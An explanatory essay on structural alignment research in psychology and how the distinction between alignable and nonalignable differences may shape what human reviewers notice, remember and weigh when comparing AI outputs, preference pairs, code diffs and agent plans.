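# How comparison structure shapes which differences human reviewers notice in AI outputs

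## What are alignable and nonalignable differences, and where do they arise in reviewing AI?

People comparing two things pay more attention to some differences than to others. Psychologists distinguish alignable differences, where both things have a value on the same dimension (two hours versus six), from nonalignable differences, where one thing has a feature with no counterpart in the other. The distinction comes from research on analogy and similarity that began in the 1980s, most of it unrelated to computers. It matters for AI because people now spend a lot of time judging AI outputs, often by comparing one with another. The reviewer may be a paid annotator, a programmer checking code or a user deciding whether to let an AI system carry out a plan. If alignable differences take up most of the reviewer's attention, a danger present in only one output could become a hidden risk, meaning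 a harmful property that the reviewer fails to notice or weigh.

A company asks an AI system how to move its customer database to a new server and gets two plans. Plan A takes the company's website offline for two hours, and Plan B takes it offline for six. Plan A also gives an outside monitoring tool a permanent administrator password, while Plan B has no such tool or password. Neither plan tests the backup that the company would need if the move went wrong, and neither mentions the omission.

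The downtime is an alignable difference and the password is a nonalignable one. The untested backup is a shared property, meaning one that is true of both plans, and here it is a flaw. A stolen administrator password can expose every customer record, and the company can lose them all if the backup turns out to be broken, so four extra hours offline is probably the least serious of the three problems. Yet seeing the two plans side by side prompts a reviewer to compare only the downtime.

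### How structural alignment works

Structural alignment sorts differences in this way by matching the parts of two things according to the roles they play. Gentner (1983) proposed it in *Structure-Mapping* to explain analogies, which a count of shared features explains badly. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but their shapes do not affect the analogy. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, extended the account to ordinary comparisons, such as between a hotel and a motel, where both the objects and the relations between them are similar.

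The account starts from what a person has in mind about each thing. A mental representation, on this view, contains objects, attributes that describe a single object, and relations that connect two or more. Some relations take other relations as their parts: "the copying causes the outage" connects two facts and not two objects. A further kind of element, which Gentner and Markman call a function, gives an object its value on a dimension. A reviewer's reading of the two plans might come out like this:

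```
Plan A
  SOFTWARE(script)    SOFTWARE(monitoring tool)
  COPY(script, old server, new server)
  CAUSE[COPY(...), OFFLINE(website)]
  DOWNTIME(website) = 2 hours
  GIVE(company, monitoring tool, password)
  PERMANENT(password)

Plan B
  SOFTWARE(script)
  COPY(script, old server, new server)
  CAUSE[COPY(...), OFFLINE(website)]
  DOWNTIME(website) = 6 hours
```

Gentner and Markman use a computer model called the structure-mapping engine to illustrate how a match forms. The model works in three stages. It first makes every pairing that is plausible on its own, even if some pairings contradict each other. For example, it pairs Plan B's script with both Plan A's script and Plan A's monitoring tool, since all three are software.

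In the second stage, the engine groups these local matches into clusters that obey two constraints. Parallel connectivity requires that when two relations match, the things they connect also match. If "copy" matches "copy", the script must match the script, the old server must match the old server, and the new server must match the new server. One-to-one mapping allows each element at most one match. Plan B's script is already matched, so the monitoring tool cannot be matched to it too, and Plan B contains nothing else that could match the tool. The password also has no match, for the same reason.

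The last stage merges the clusters into one or a few interpretations, each as large as consistency allows. At this stage, people favor matches that preserve a connected system of relations over those that preserve a collection of separate facts, a preference called systematicity. Gentner's 1983 paper illustrates this by comparing an atom to the solar system. "More massive than" carries over from the sun and a planet to the nucleus and an electron, but "hotter than" does not, because only mass helps explain why one body revolves around the other.

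Suppose that Plan B in the database example also has the company email its customers two hours before the outage. "Two hours" then appears in both plans. Matching only identical items would pair the length of Plan A's outage with the notice given for Plan B's. Matching by role instead pairs Plan A's two hours offline with Plan B's six, because each is the length of an outage that the copying causes. People also match by role in the proportion 1:3 :: 3:9, pairing 1 with 3 and 3 with 9 rather than the two identical threes.

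This process produces two kinds of difference. *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (Gentner and Markman, 1994) defines commonalities as the elements of the matching structure, and alignable differences as nonidentical elements that the match puts in correspondence. Nonalignable differences are not connected to the common structure. Alignable differences therefore depend on similarities. For example, two and six hours are comparable only because both plans take a website down to copy a database.

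The backup is untested in both plans, but neither text says so. A reviewer who reads only what is there will not include this flaw in the representation of either plan, so it cannot be matched even as a commonality. If both plans had stated that nobody would test the backup, the two statements would have matched and the reviewer would at least have seen the flaw, though it would still have given no reason to choose one plan over the other.

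Analogy researchers now agree on most of this. In *Analogy*, an encyclopedia entry, Gentner (2025) describes considerable convergence on the core properties of the process, including that differences in matching roles "tend to pop out". Gentner founded the theory, so this is not an independent assessment. Researchers still dispute whether matches should get extra credit for depth, meaning relations nested inside other relations, as they do in the structure-mapping engine. Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026) argue in *SMTB* that depth often reflects an arbitrary choice of notation. Their own matching program scores matches by the amount of connected structure, with no bonus for nesting.

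They also show that the older engine can be too strict. Given the equations 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9, it matches the left-hand sides but fails to match the equations as wholes, because the 3 and the 2 of "3²" have no partners in the second equation. Their program still matches the equations as wholes and confines the difference to the right-hand side. This example concerns software and does not settle how people match things, but it resembles a case reviewers meet constantly, in which two documents mostly agree and some small part of one has no partner in the other.

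### The same password beside a different plan

Whether a difference is alignable depends on the pair of plans being compared. If Plan A is compared with a Plan C that gives the monitoring tool a temporary password, which expires when the move is over, both plans give the tool a password. The difference between a permanent password and a temporary one is then as clearly alignable as the difference between two and six hours of downtime. Conversely, downtime can become nonalignable. If the alternative is to leave the database where it is and buy more storage, Plan A's two hours of downtime may correspond to nothing. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) made a more general version of this point in *Respects for Similarity*, arguing that the process of comparison itself helps to fix the respects in which people compare things.

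Whether a difference is alignable depends on how a particular person represents the pair. Gentner and Markman stress that comparison works on a person's current representations, which include goals, context and long-term knowledge as well as the words on the page. This complicates the treatment of absences. One might object that every nonalignable difference is actually alignable, since one item has the feature and the other lacks it.

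When Gentner and Markman sorted the differences that students had written down in their 1994 experiments, they counted plain negation as nonalignable ("You read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten"). They made an exception where people generally represent the absence as a property in its own right, as with a convertible, which is specifically a car without a roof.

Most readers of Plan B don't think about passwords, so by that rule they don't represent it as a plan that gives no outsider a password. A security engineer who checks every plan for who gets access might well represent Plan B as granting access to nobody. For that engineer, Plan A's password corresponds to something in Plan B, which makes the difference alignable. The same pair of plans can therefore have different alignable differences for different reviewers.

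The theory also explains how an unmatched element can come to mind. When a fact in one representation connects to the matched structure but is missing from the other representation, the engine projects it across as a candidate inference, a guess that needs checking. The monitoring tool in Plan A only watches, and nothing else in the plan depends on it. If it did the copying, a reviewer might wonder what does the copying in Plan B, and with what access. Similarly, someone who recalls an earlier migration with a tested backup may project the test onto Plan A, look for it and find it missing. This may not happen often in practice, since people tend to recall earlier cases that resemble the present one on the surface, and often fail to recall those that share only its structure.

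An older account of similarity draws no such line between differences. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a set of features. The similarity of *a* to *b*, whose feature sets are A and B, is then

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The first term covers the features that both objects have, and the other two cover what only *a* has and what only *b* has. The function f measures how salient the features are, and θ, α and β set the weight of each term. For the database plans, A − B contains "offline for two hours" and "permanent password for an outside tool", and B − A contains "offline for six hours". The password can count for a lot if the reviewer finds it alarming, because f depends on such things as intensity and familiarity. But the formula doesn't distinguish between distinctive features that have a counterpart on the other side and those that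 don't.

The two models differ less than they seem to. Tversky could represent a dimension as a series of nested sets, in which a louder tone has all the features of a quieter one and some more. Six hours of downtime would likewise include all the features of two hours. Tversky also let salience vary with context and task, and a defender of the model could stipulate that features with counterparts are more salient. Gentner and Markman concede that Tversky's model allows features to be treated as independent but does not require it. However, structure-mapping predicts in advance which features will become more salient, while in the set model this has to be estimated from data.

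### Where reviewers compare AI outputs

Experiments with word pairs, pictures and consumer choices have given the theory a good deal of support. But no known experiment varies whether a difference is alignable while people review AI outputs, so the theory's implications for AI review are mostly inferred. The inference also assumes that reviewers have taken in what they are comparing. That is easy in laboratory tasks, where a drawing of a boy and a fish takes a second to absorb. But an AI system's plan can run to several pages, and a reviewer who skims past the line about the password has missed it before any matching begins.

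Comparison is most explicit in the collection of training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping how language models behave, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. Each choice is recorded as a preference label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, studied whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's stored memories of them. Participants saw two answers to one of their own past questions side by side, one written with access to those memories and one without, and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

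Such labels are noisy. When ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favored the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and in 59% of those where they had first rated it only "slightly better". Each label also records only which answer won and by how much, not which differences decided it. Participants could add a note explaining their choice but did not have to.

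Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual mathematics. If the answer that the reviewer chose has the score r_c and the rejected one r_r, the reward model's probability for the reviewer's choice is

P = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

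The probability P that the reward model assigns to the chosen answer is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 88% when the chosen answer leads by two points. Training makes the recorded choices more probable by adjusting the reward model to minimize −log P over all the labels. For one pair, this penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. In the last step, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores each answer separately at this stage, although it learned from pairs.

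Alignability is a property of a pair, so it depends on how pairs are selected. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences traceable to memory. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes an earlier practice of training several reward models and sending reviewers the pairs on which the models disagree most. Both methods affect alignability, though neither is designed to. An aside about the user's job that appears only in the answer written with memory is likely to be a nonalignable difference. If a model with memory had written both answers, the other answer might have contained a comparable aside.

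AI models now supply some of these judgments. According to Lambert, academic studies find that preference data from AI judges performs about as well as human data, though the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

In code review, the reviewer usually compares the AI's output with the existing program. A programmer checking an AI-written change typically looks at a diff, which displays the lines the change would remove and add. If the change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the diff shows the old and new lines together, and the difference is alignable. If the change adds a function that writes customers' email addresses to a log file, the diff marks the function as an addition, but no old line corresponds to it, so the difference is nonalignable. A security check missing from both versions, like the untested backup, does not appear in the diff.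 Diffs also match text rather than roles, so when a function moves to another file, a diff may show a deletion in one place and an addition in another, and the reviewer has to work out that the two correspond.

The remaining setting is plan approval. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands, browsing websites or using other software, can write out a plan and wait for a person's consent. Sometimes it offers alternatives, as with Plan A and Plan B, and the user chooses between them, which psychologists call joint evaluation. Often it offers a single plan to accept or refuse, which is separate evaluation, and people's verdicts can differ between the two. A user who sees only Plan A can still compare it with a plan from last year or a rough idea of how a migration should go, but which features have counterparts then depends on what the user remembers. A user whose last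 migration used a password that expired can compare that password with the permanent one in Plan A. A user who has never moved a database can't make that comparison, and also has no six-hour outage in mind to make a two-hour one look good.

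## Do people notice and remember differences better when they line up?

If alignable differences depend on similarities, people should find it easier to name a difference between a hotel and a motel than between a hotel and a tape deck. Gentner and Markman tested this prediction in 1994, partly because it is counterintuitive. Almost anything true of a hotel is false of a tape deck, so that pair offers far more differences to choose from.

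In 1993, Markman and Gentner had already found a hint that this might be right. They asked people to list what pairs of words had in common and how they differed. People listed more shared properties for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones, but about the same number of differences for both. Similar pairs drew more alignable differences and fewer nonalignable ones than dissimilar pairs did. Pairs with more listed shared properties also had more alignable differences, but not more nonalignable ones. Overall, people listed more alignable differences than nonalignable ones.

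### Five minutes and forty word pairs

In the first of the 1994 experiments, 32 students at Northwestern University each got a sheet with 40 word pairs and had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could. The experimenters warned them that they would not finish and told them to do the easiest pairs first. Half the pairs were similar (kitten and cat) and half were not (kitten and newspaper). Another 40 students had rated the pairs on a nine-point similarity scale, where the similar pairs averaged 7.00 and the dissimilar ones 1.67. The experimenters also re-paired the words between two versions of the sheet, so a few unusually easy words could not have produced the result. For example, "light bulb" appeared beside "candle" for some students and beside "cat" for others.

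Two raters sorted the answers by their wording. They counted a difference as alignable if the student gave contrasting properties ("A hotel is expensive; a motel is cheap") or made an explicit comparison ("more expensive than"). Nearly everything else counted as nonalignable. The raters ignored remarks about the words themselves, such as their first letters. They agreed on 97% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

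Students found a difference for nearly twice as many similar pairs as dissimilar ones, and almost all of the gap lay in alignable differences.

| Average number of differences per student | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
| Experiment 1, nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Experiment 1, total | 11.44 | 5.88 |
| Experiment 2, alignable | 15.63 | 11.54 |
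| Experiment 2, nonalignable | 2.79 | 2.25 |
| Experiment 2, total | 18.42 | 13.79 |

Scoring by wording may overstate how often students noticed matched facts. Suppose a student notices only that a motel has parking outside each room and then, to finish the sentence, adds that a hotel has a garage. The raters would count that as an alignable difference, although the student began with a fact about one side. People often phrase comparisons in balanced halves like this, but that habit can't explain why students got through so many more of the similar pairs.

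Another explanation, harder to dismiss, was that similar pairs such as "hotel and motel" may have drawn students' attention, so that they ran out of time before reaching the dissimilar pairs on the same sheet. The gap would then reflect which pairs students attended to, not how easily they found differences. So in the second experiment Gentner and Markman gave 24 students only similar pairs and another 24 only dissimilar ones. If neglect of the dissimilar pairs had caused the gap, it should have disappeared or reversed.

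The gap shrank but did not disappear. Students with similar pairs listed about a third more differences than those with dissimilar pairs, compared with nearly twice as many in the first experiment. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from students choosing which pairs to work on. But they were told to start with the easy ones, so their choices are also some evidence that similar pairs were easier.

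Perhaps the most telling result is that students who saw only dissimilar pairs, such as "hotel and tape deck", still listed mostly alignable differences (84%), even though such pairs have many nonalignable ones. They mostly did this by comparing the things more abstractly, by what each is for (54% of their answers) or what sort of thing it is (20%). Students with similar pairs gave more varied and specific answers, about parts, size, power source, temperature and age. This variety suggests that those students weren't just applying one convenient dimension, such as size, to every pair.

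If reviewers behave the same way, they would make general remarks when comparing Plan A with leaving the database where it is, such as that one plan moves the data and the other buys storage. They would list specific differences between Plan A and Plan B, because those plans have so much in common. But most of these differences would be in attributes for which both plans have a value.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the word-pair results. First, each student gave only one difference per pair, under time pressure, so the experiments measured which difference comes to mind first. A reviewer who has twenty minutes and is asked to list every difference might well mention the password. Second, Gentner and Markman leave open the possibility that some other instruction would make differences easier to find in dissimilar pairs, and the experiments didn't ask students to look for what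 only one side had.

The preference may extend to differences that people make up. Gentner and Markman cite Karmiloff-Smith (1990), who asked children to draw people that do not exist. The children tended to draw mostly ordinary figures with a few alignable changes, such as two heads or three legs. Adults might imagine failures in a similar way, though this is a guess that goes well beyond evidence from children's drawings. If they do, someone asked how a migration might go wrong could think of a longer outage before thinking of an outsider with a password.

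### The same object with and without a counterpart

The listing experiments compare different facts with each other, so some of those facts may have been more noticeable on their own. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping an object the same and changing whether it has a counterpart.

If one drawing shows an archer aiming at a target and a second shows the archer aiming at a bird, the difference is alignable because the bird plays the target's role. If the second drawing instead shows the archer aiming at a target, with the bird in a tree behind it, nothing in the first drawing corresponds to the bird. Markman and Gentner compared these two situations in a 1996 study, using pairs of pictures. They found that the same change to an object affected people's similarity ratings more when the object had a counterpart in the other picture than when it did not.

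A year later, Markman and Gentner applied the same idea to recall in *The Effects of Alignability on Memory* (1997). They made ten sets of three drawings. In one set, the main drawing shows a farmyard where a farmer shouts at a pig that is spraying mud on a tractor, and a helicopter blows a hayloft over. Some participants saw the farmyard beside a drawing of someone angry at a baby who is making a mess on a wall, so the pig corresponded to the baby and the helicopter had no counterpart. Others saw it beside a drawing of a fan blowing something over, so the helicopter corresponded to the fan and the pig had no counterpart.

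The 36 participants, all from the Columbia University community, rated how similar the two drawings in each pair were. After about half an hour on an unrelated study, they saw one object from each main drawing, such as the pig, and wrote down everything they could remember about the picture it came from. They recalled an average of 2.35 pieces of information when the object had been an alignable difference and 1.32 when it had been a nonalignable one. They remembered at least one thing correctly in 55% of cases with an alignable cue and 37% with a nonalignable one. They also made fewer mistakes after alignable cues, with an average of 0.40 details from the wrong picture against 0.64, so they weren't just writing more.

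Each object appeared both with and without a counterpart, so Markman and Gentner could check whether objects like the pig were just more memorable than objects like the helicopter. For example, they could compare how much the pig prompted people to recall when they had seen the baby and when they had seen the fan. Of the twenty objects, fifteen prompted more recall when they had had a counterpart, three prompted the same amount and two prompted less. For one farmyard object, people recalled an average of 4.67 pieces of information after the comparison that gave it a counterpart, and 2.44 after the other. Each average comes from only nine people, so the results for single pictures don't mean much, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to the objects themselves.

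How similar the two pictures seemed overall did not matter either. Participants gave nearly identical similarity ratings to pairs they later remembered something about (4.84) and pairs they remembered nothing about (4.86).

The experiment showed people the pig and measured how much of the rest of the scene they could recall, not whether they remembered the pig itself. The closest equivalent in AI review would be a user who approves Plan A, hears the monitoring tool mentioned the next day, and can't say what access it has.

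Markman and Gentner also had no group that studied the farmyard by itself. Their participants remembered more from matched objects than from unmatched ones, but without that group we can't tell whether comparison strengthened memory for what matched or weakened memory for what didn't. Only a weakening would mean that showing Plan B to a reviewer makes the password in Plan A harder to remember than if the reviewer had seen Plan A alone. The listing experiments leave the same question open, because everyone in them was comparing something.

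### Inventing the missing counterpart

When only one of two options has some feature, people sometimes remember that feature but also falsely remember a contrasting one in the other option. Mather, Knight and McCaffrey (2005) found this in both younger and older adults who had chosen between options, according to *Memory for choices in Alzheimer's disease* (Budson, Mather and Chong, 2006).

A reviewer who did this with the database plans might recall that Plan B gave the monitoring tool a temporary password, although Plan B has no monitoring tool. The reviewer would have noticed the password in Plan A, so this differs from the neglect that the recall experiment suggests. But Plan A's password would now look like one side of an ordinary trade-off between two ways of granting access. When explaining the decision to a colleague a week later, the reviewer could describe a version of Plan B that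 nobody proposed.

Budson and colleagues looked for the same effect in patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and did not find it. They suggest that these patients are less likely to compare options feature by feature. This fits the idea that the invented features are a by-product of comparison, but the effect might also be missing because the patients' memory is poor in general.

Expertise may make the problem worse. In four studies, Mehta (2011) examined false recall among experts comparing products. Mehta argues that experts feel more accountable for their judgments, attempt a more detailed comparison, and so fill in values for features that one product's description never mentioned. Novices don't feel the same pressure and mostly attend to the differences that already line up. Both habits could cause mistakes in AI review. A novice might miss the password, while a security engineer might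 catch it but later misremember what Plan B had said about access. The engineer's error is probably the less dangerous of the two while the plans are still on the screen to check, but it becomes more serious when people decide from memory.

Choosing can also distort memory. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (*Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, 2017) reviewed experiments on whether people remember their choices as better than they were. The best-supported error is attaching a feature to the wrong option, such as remembering that the house you bought had the view from the house you turned down. In one experiment, people chose between grocery stores and between apartments described by an equal mix of alignable and nonalignable features. Their memories generally favored the chosen option more for alignable features. So a difference that lines up may be easier to remember but still be remembered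 inaccurately. However, Lind and colleagues found the same bias in studies with mostly nonalignable features, and they conclude that the role of alignability needs more research, especially for memories of things that were never presented.

### What reviewers would list and recall from the two plans

The participants in these experiments weren't judging AI outputs, so applying the results to reviewers is a prediction. If reviewers were asked to quickly name one difference between Plan A and Plan B, most would probably name the downtime. If they were asked to list every difference, many would still start with the downtime, and some would also mention the password. They wouldn't mention the untested backup in either case, because it isn't a difference between the plans.

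A day later, reviewers reminded of the outage should remember that copying the database caused it and that it lasted two hours in one plan and six in the other. Reviewers reminded of the monitoring tool should remember less, and more of what they remember would be wrong. Some might remember an access arrangement in Plan B that never existed.

The materials in the experiments give some reason to doubt that the results apply to reviewers. Students had nothing at stake in the difference between a kitten and a cat, and neither the pig nor the helicopter posed any danger to the person looking at it. A permanent administrator password in the hands of an outside company might alarm a reviewer enough to stand out even if the other plan has nothing corresponding to it. The word pairs also made students search their own knowledge of hotels and tape decks, whereas the features of a plan are written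 on the page, where a careful reader can find them. The samples were also small, with 116 people analyzed in total across the two listing experiments and the recall experiment, all from two American universities. Estes and Hasson have since challenged the general claim that alignable differences matter more. Finally, a reviewer who notices the downtime first may still decide on the basis of the password, since noticing a difference is separate from giving it weight in a choice.

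The design of the recall experiment would carry over to AI review almost unchanged, with Plan A replacing the farmyard and the password replacing the pig. Half the reviewers would see Plan A beside Plan B, which has no monitoring tool. The other half would see it beside Plan C, which gives the tool a temporary password. Every reviewer would read the same sentence about Plan A's permanent password, so its wording and danger could not explain any gap between the groups. If the theory holds for AI outputs, more reviewers in the Plan C group should list the password as a difference, and that group should also recall more of Plan A when the monitoring tool is mentioned the next day.

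## Do those differences also count for more when people choose?

A reviewer can notice every difference between Plan A and Plan B and still choose badly by giving one difference too little weight. Suppose Plan A's four fewer hours offline are worth 4 points to the company, and its permanent password is a 10-point drawback. Plan A is then 6 points worse than Plan B. But if the reviewer gives the password only 30% of its proper weight, because Plan B has nothing to compare it with, Plan A seems 1 point better.

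This could happen even to someone who remembers the password well. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) reports a series of studies in which about 3,000 travelers and museum visitors mostly chose between products whose descriptions had gaps. In a recall test, people correctly remembered which facts were missing in 97% of cases. They also remembered a stated value better when the other product had no such value, perhaps because someone who has seen both values only needs to remember which is better. Yet in the same series of studies, the gaps changed what people chose. People who remember an unmatched fact well may therefore still not give it the proper weight.

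### Predicting students' grades

Early evidence about weight comes from a task with students instead of products. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare two high school students and predict how their college grades would differ. Both students had a score for one thing, such as English skills. Each also had a score that the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for Student A and need to achieve success for Student B. A simple model of the prediction is

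predicted gap = w₁ (English of A − English of B) + w₂ (aptitude of A) − w₃ (need to achieve of B)

where each w is the weight that a person gives to a measure. Statistical analysis of many predictions can estimate these weights. The same measure got more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did, so a belief that English predicts grades better than motivation can't explain the result.

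The effect was also hard to remove. Over five experiments, Slovic and MacPhillamy tried warning people not to give the shared measure extra weight, and tried showing them correct answers and rewarding accuracy, but neither approach helped. The effect appeared whether or not the measures had the same average and spread, so unfamiliar scales probably didn't cause it. If this carries over to AI review, telling annotators in the guidelines not to neglect what only one answer contains would do little.

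Slovic and MacPhillamy's explanation is that comparing two things on one dimension takes less mental work than comparing across dimensions. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and Choice*, argue that people compare at the most concrete level they can. It is easier to weigh Schumann against Mendelssohn than against the Beatles. Likewise, a reviewer can subtract two hours from six straight away, but has to decide what an hour and a password are each worth before comparing them. Older theories of choice ignored this difference in effort. They assumed instead that people convert every advantage and drawback to a single scale of value and add up the totals, in which case Plan A's password would count fully even without a counterpart in the other plan.

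Kivetz and Simonson cite *Attribute-Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals* (Nowlis and Simonson, 1997) as evidence that shoppers often have great difficulty using a value with nothing to compare it to. A shopper may clearly prefer a six-minute drive to an eighteen-minute one but have only a vague idea of how good six minutes is.

### Important facts with nothing to match them

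Markman and Medin (1995) found that people who chose between video games mentioned more alignable than nonalignable differences when justifying their choices. But the facts they left out may have been trivial, and people might make the extra effort when a fact matters enough. Lindemann and Markman (1996), in *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, therefore varied importance as well.

They gave 56 people from the Columbia University community four pairs of invented colleges and asked which college in each pair a younger brother or sister should apply to. Each pair had two alignable differences, such as the housing at both colleges, and two nonalignable ones, such as the quality of teaching at only one. They rotated the sentences between versions, so each fact had a counterpart for some people but not for others. After each choice, 32 people typed a justification, while the other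 24 thought aloud as they chose. A separate group rated how important each fact was.

| Average number of properties mentioned per person | Alignable | Nonalignable |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons, more important facts | 1.72 | 0.91 |
| Written reasons, less important facts | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Thinking aloud, more important facts | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Thinking aloud, less important facts | 2.92 | 2.08 |

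People mentioned facts that lined up across the options more often than facts that didn't, even though the ones that didn't were more important. One participant, choosing between "Mountwell" and "Hillsdale", compared how accessible the professors were and how many programs each college offered, then picked Hillsdale. The participant remarked that the two colleges were "just really similar" and never mentioned Hillsdale's excellent reputation or Mountwell's emphasis on teaching. Columbia students rate both of these among the most important things about a college.

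These numbers are weaker evidence than they look because each alignable property had two chances to come up. It took up two sentences, one for each college, while a nonalignable property took up one, and Lindemann and Markman counted a property once however often someone mentioned it. If every sentence had been equally likely to prompt a mention, the nonalignable totals imply about 3.2 alignable properties per person in the written reasons and 5.7 when thinking aloud. The actual figures were 2.9 and 6.0, so repetition alone could account for most or all of the overall gap. Repetition, rather than structural alignment, may have the same effect in AI review, since a reviewer comparing two plans that both discuss downtime reads about it twice.

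The facts also differed only modestly in importance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the "less important" facts averaged between 2.73 and 3.60 and the "more important" ones between 3.75 and 4.40. None of the facts was negative. People might have mentioned that a college had recently lost its accreditation even without a comparable fact about the other college.

Lindemann and Markman's ratings suggest why people rely on matched facts. The experimenters paired each positive statement about a college with a neutral one on the same topic and asked people to rate the statements on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. In the twelve pairs where people clearly saw the positive statement as better, it scored 2.22 points higher when people rated the two together, but only 1.11 points higher when different people rated each statement alone. Much of the difference arose because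 people rated the neutral statements higher when they saw them alone. If the same happens with mildly bad features of a plan, a reviewer might find one acceptable when there is no better alternative to compare it with.

A person can mention the professors but decide based on reputation, so mentions don't necessarily show what drives a choice. A gambling experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1986), which Medin and colleagues reinterpret in terms of alignment, measured choices directly. People chose between two boxes of marbles, and the color of the marble they drew determined what they won or lost. One group chose between boxes A and B, and another between C and D.

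| Box | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |

Boxes C and D are boxes A and B, respectively, with some marbles repainted. The chances of each win and loss are the same, so C beats D by an average of 20 cents a draw, just as A beats B. Everyone in the first group chose A over B, but 58% of the second group chose D over C. If you compare C and D color by color, the largest difference is the green marble, which wins $30 in D and loses $10 in C.

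The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because D also lists two ways to win and one to lose, while C lists one way to win and two to lose. But it shows that people can have every fact in front of them and still choose the worse option when the labels lead them to match the wrong items. Two AI-written plans might each have a section headed "Security", one about encrypting the data and the other about who holds the passwords. A reviewer who compares these sections as if they covered the same issue would be making a similar mistake.

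### A better option that comes second

People often encounter options one at a time and compare each new one with those they already know. Marketing researchers care about this because the first brand in a market tends to keep an advantage over later ones. Zhang and Markman (1998), in *Overcoming the Early Entrant Advantage*, asked when a better later brand can overtake the first.

In three experiments, people learned about a first brand and then about later brands with alignable or nonalignable differences from it. They remembered the alignable differences better and listed them more often when describing how they had formed their judgments. People could come to prefer a later brand with better attributes than the first if those advantages were alignable, but later brands with nonalignable advantages did not overtake the first.

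This puts the later brand at a disadvantage because of the order in which people learn about the two. They learn about the first brand with no rival in mind, so they can consider its attributes without comparing them. They then use the first brand as the standard for judging the second. An improvement on something the first brand already offers stands out in that comparison, which helps it count in the choice, but an entirely new kind of benefit has no counterpart and doesn't get that help.

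Something similar could happen when an AI agent proposes Plan A, the user warms to it, and the agent then offers a safer alternative. Plan C replaces Plan A's permanent password with a temporary one, so it improves on something the user has already read about. Suppose a Plan D keeps the permanent password but restores the backup on a spare machine before the move, to check that it works. Plan A doesn't mention testing, so most users would have nothing to compare this advantage with. Zhang and Markman's result predicts that users would switch to Plan C more readily than to Plan D, even if a broken backup is the greater danger. This is an inference from research on consumer brands, and no known experiment has tested it with AI plans.

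Later marketing research is more mixed. Besharat, Langan and Nguyen (2016), in *Fashionably late*, found that a latecomer can also surpass the first brand with a new, nonalignable attribute. *Can Followers Overcome Pioneers?* (2010) found, in three experiments on brand extensions (new products sold under an established name), that later extensions with better alignable attributes easily beat earlier ones when the product suited the parent brand, but not when it suited the brand poorly. So a counterpart probably helps an advantage count, without being necessary or sufficient.

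### Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A

If the weight of a fact depends on whether the other option has a counterpart, a person's preferences can run in a circle. Kivetz and Simonson produced such circles by describing three options and leaving a different fact out of each description. These were their health clubs:

| | Club A | Club B | Club C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee ($200 to $550) | $230 | $420 | not stated |
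| Exercise machines (poor to excellent) | average | not stated | very good |
| Driving time (5 to 30 minutes) | not stated | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |

Any two clubs share exactly one attribute. Clubs A and B both state a fee, B and C both state a driving time, and C and A both describe their machines. In each pair, most people chose the club that does better on the shared attribute.

Rough arithmetic shows how the circle arises. If every attribute is put on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is best, using the ranges in the table, the fees become 9.1 for Club A and 3.7 for Club B, and the driving times become 9.6 for Club B and 4.8 for Club C. Average machines count as 5, very good ones as 8, and anything not stated as 5, the middle of the scale. Club A then leads Club B by 5.4 points on the fee and trails by 4.6 on driving time.

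| Comparison | Lead on the shared attribute | Lead on the other two | Total at full weight | Total with the other two at half weight | Share who chose this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +5.4 (fee) | −4.6 | +0.8 | +3.10 | 66% |
| B over C | +4.8 (driving time) | −4.3 | +0.5 | +2.65 | 65% |
| C over A | +3.0 (machines) | −4.3 | −1.3 | +0.85 | 70% |

When the unshared attributes count at full weight, each club has one fixed score, so the three totals add up to zero and can't all be positive. Club A beats both of the others, and there is no circle. Once those attributes count for less than about 70% of their full weight, Club C beats Club A, which completes the circle. The point values are illustrative, but the shares in the last column come from Kivetz and Simonson. Kivetz and Simonson found the same pattern with portable computers, yogurts, cordless phones and candidates for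 Congress.

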